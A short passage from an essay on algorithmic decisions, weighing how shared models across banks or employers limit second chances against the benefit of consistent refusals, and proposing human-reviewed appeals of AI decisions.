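Further chances also help people who were rightly refused. If each of the three banks wrongly accepts 20 per cent of unreliable borrowers, 49 per cent of those borrowers will find a lender when the banks' mistakes are independent, compared with 20 per cent when the banks share a model. Differing decisions are therefore most valuable where a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong acceptance. That may be true of a job interview, but probably not of a prescription for an addictive drug.

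An organisation can make its first decisions consistent and still offer a real appeal. It could test its AI for random differences between runs, then send appeals to a person who is allowed to make exceptions and who reads the file before seeing the AI's answer.
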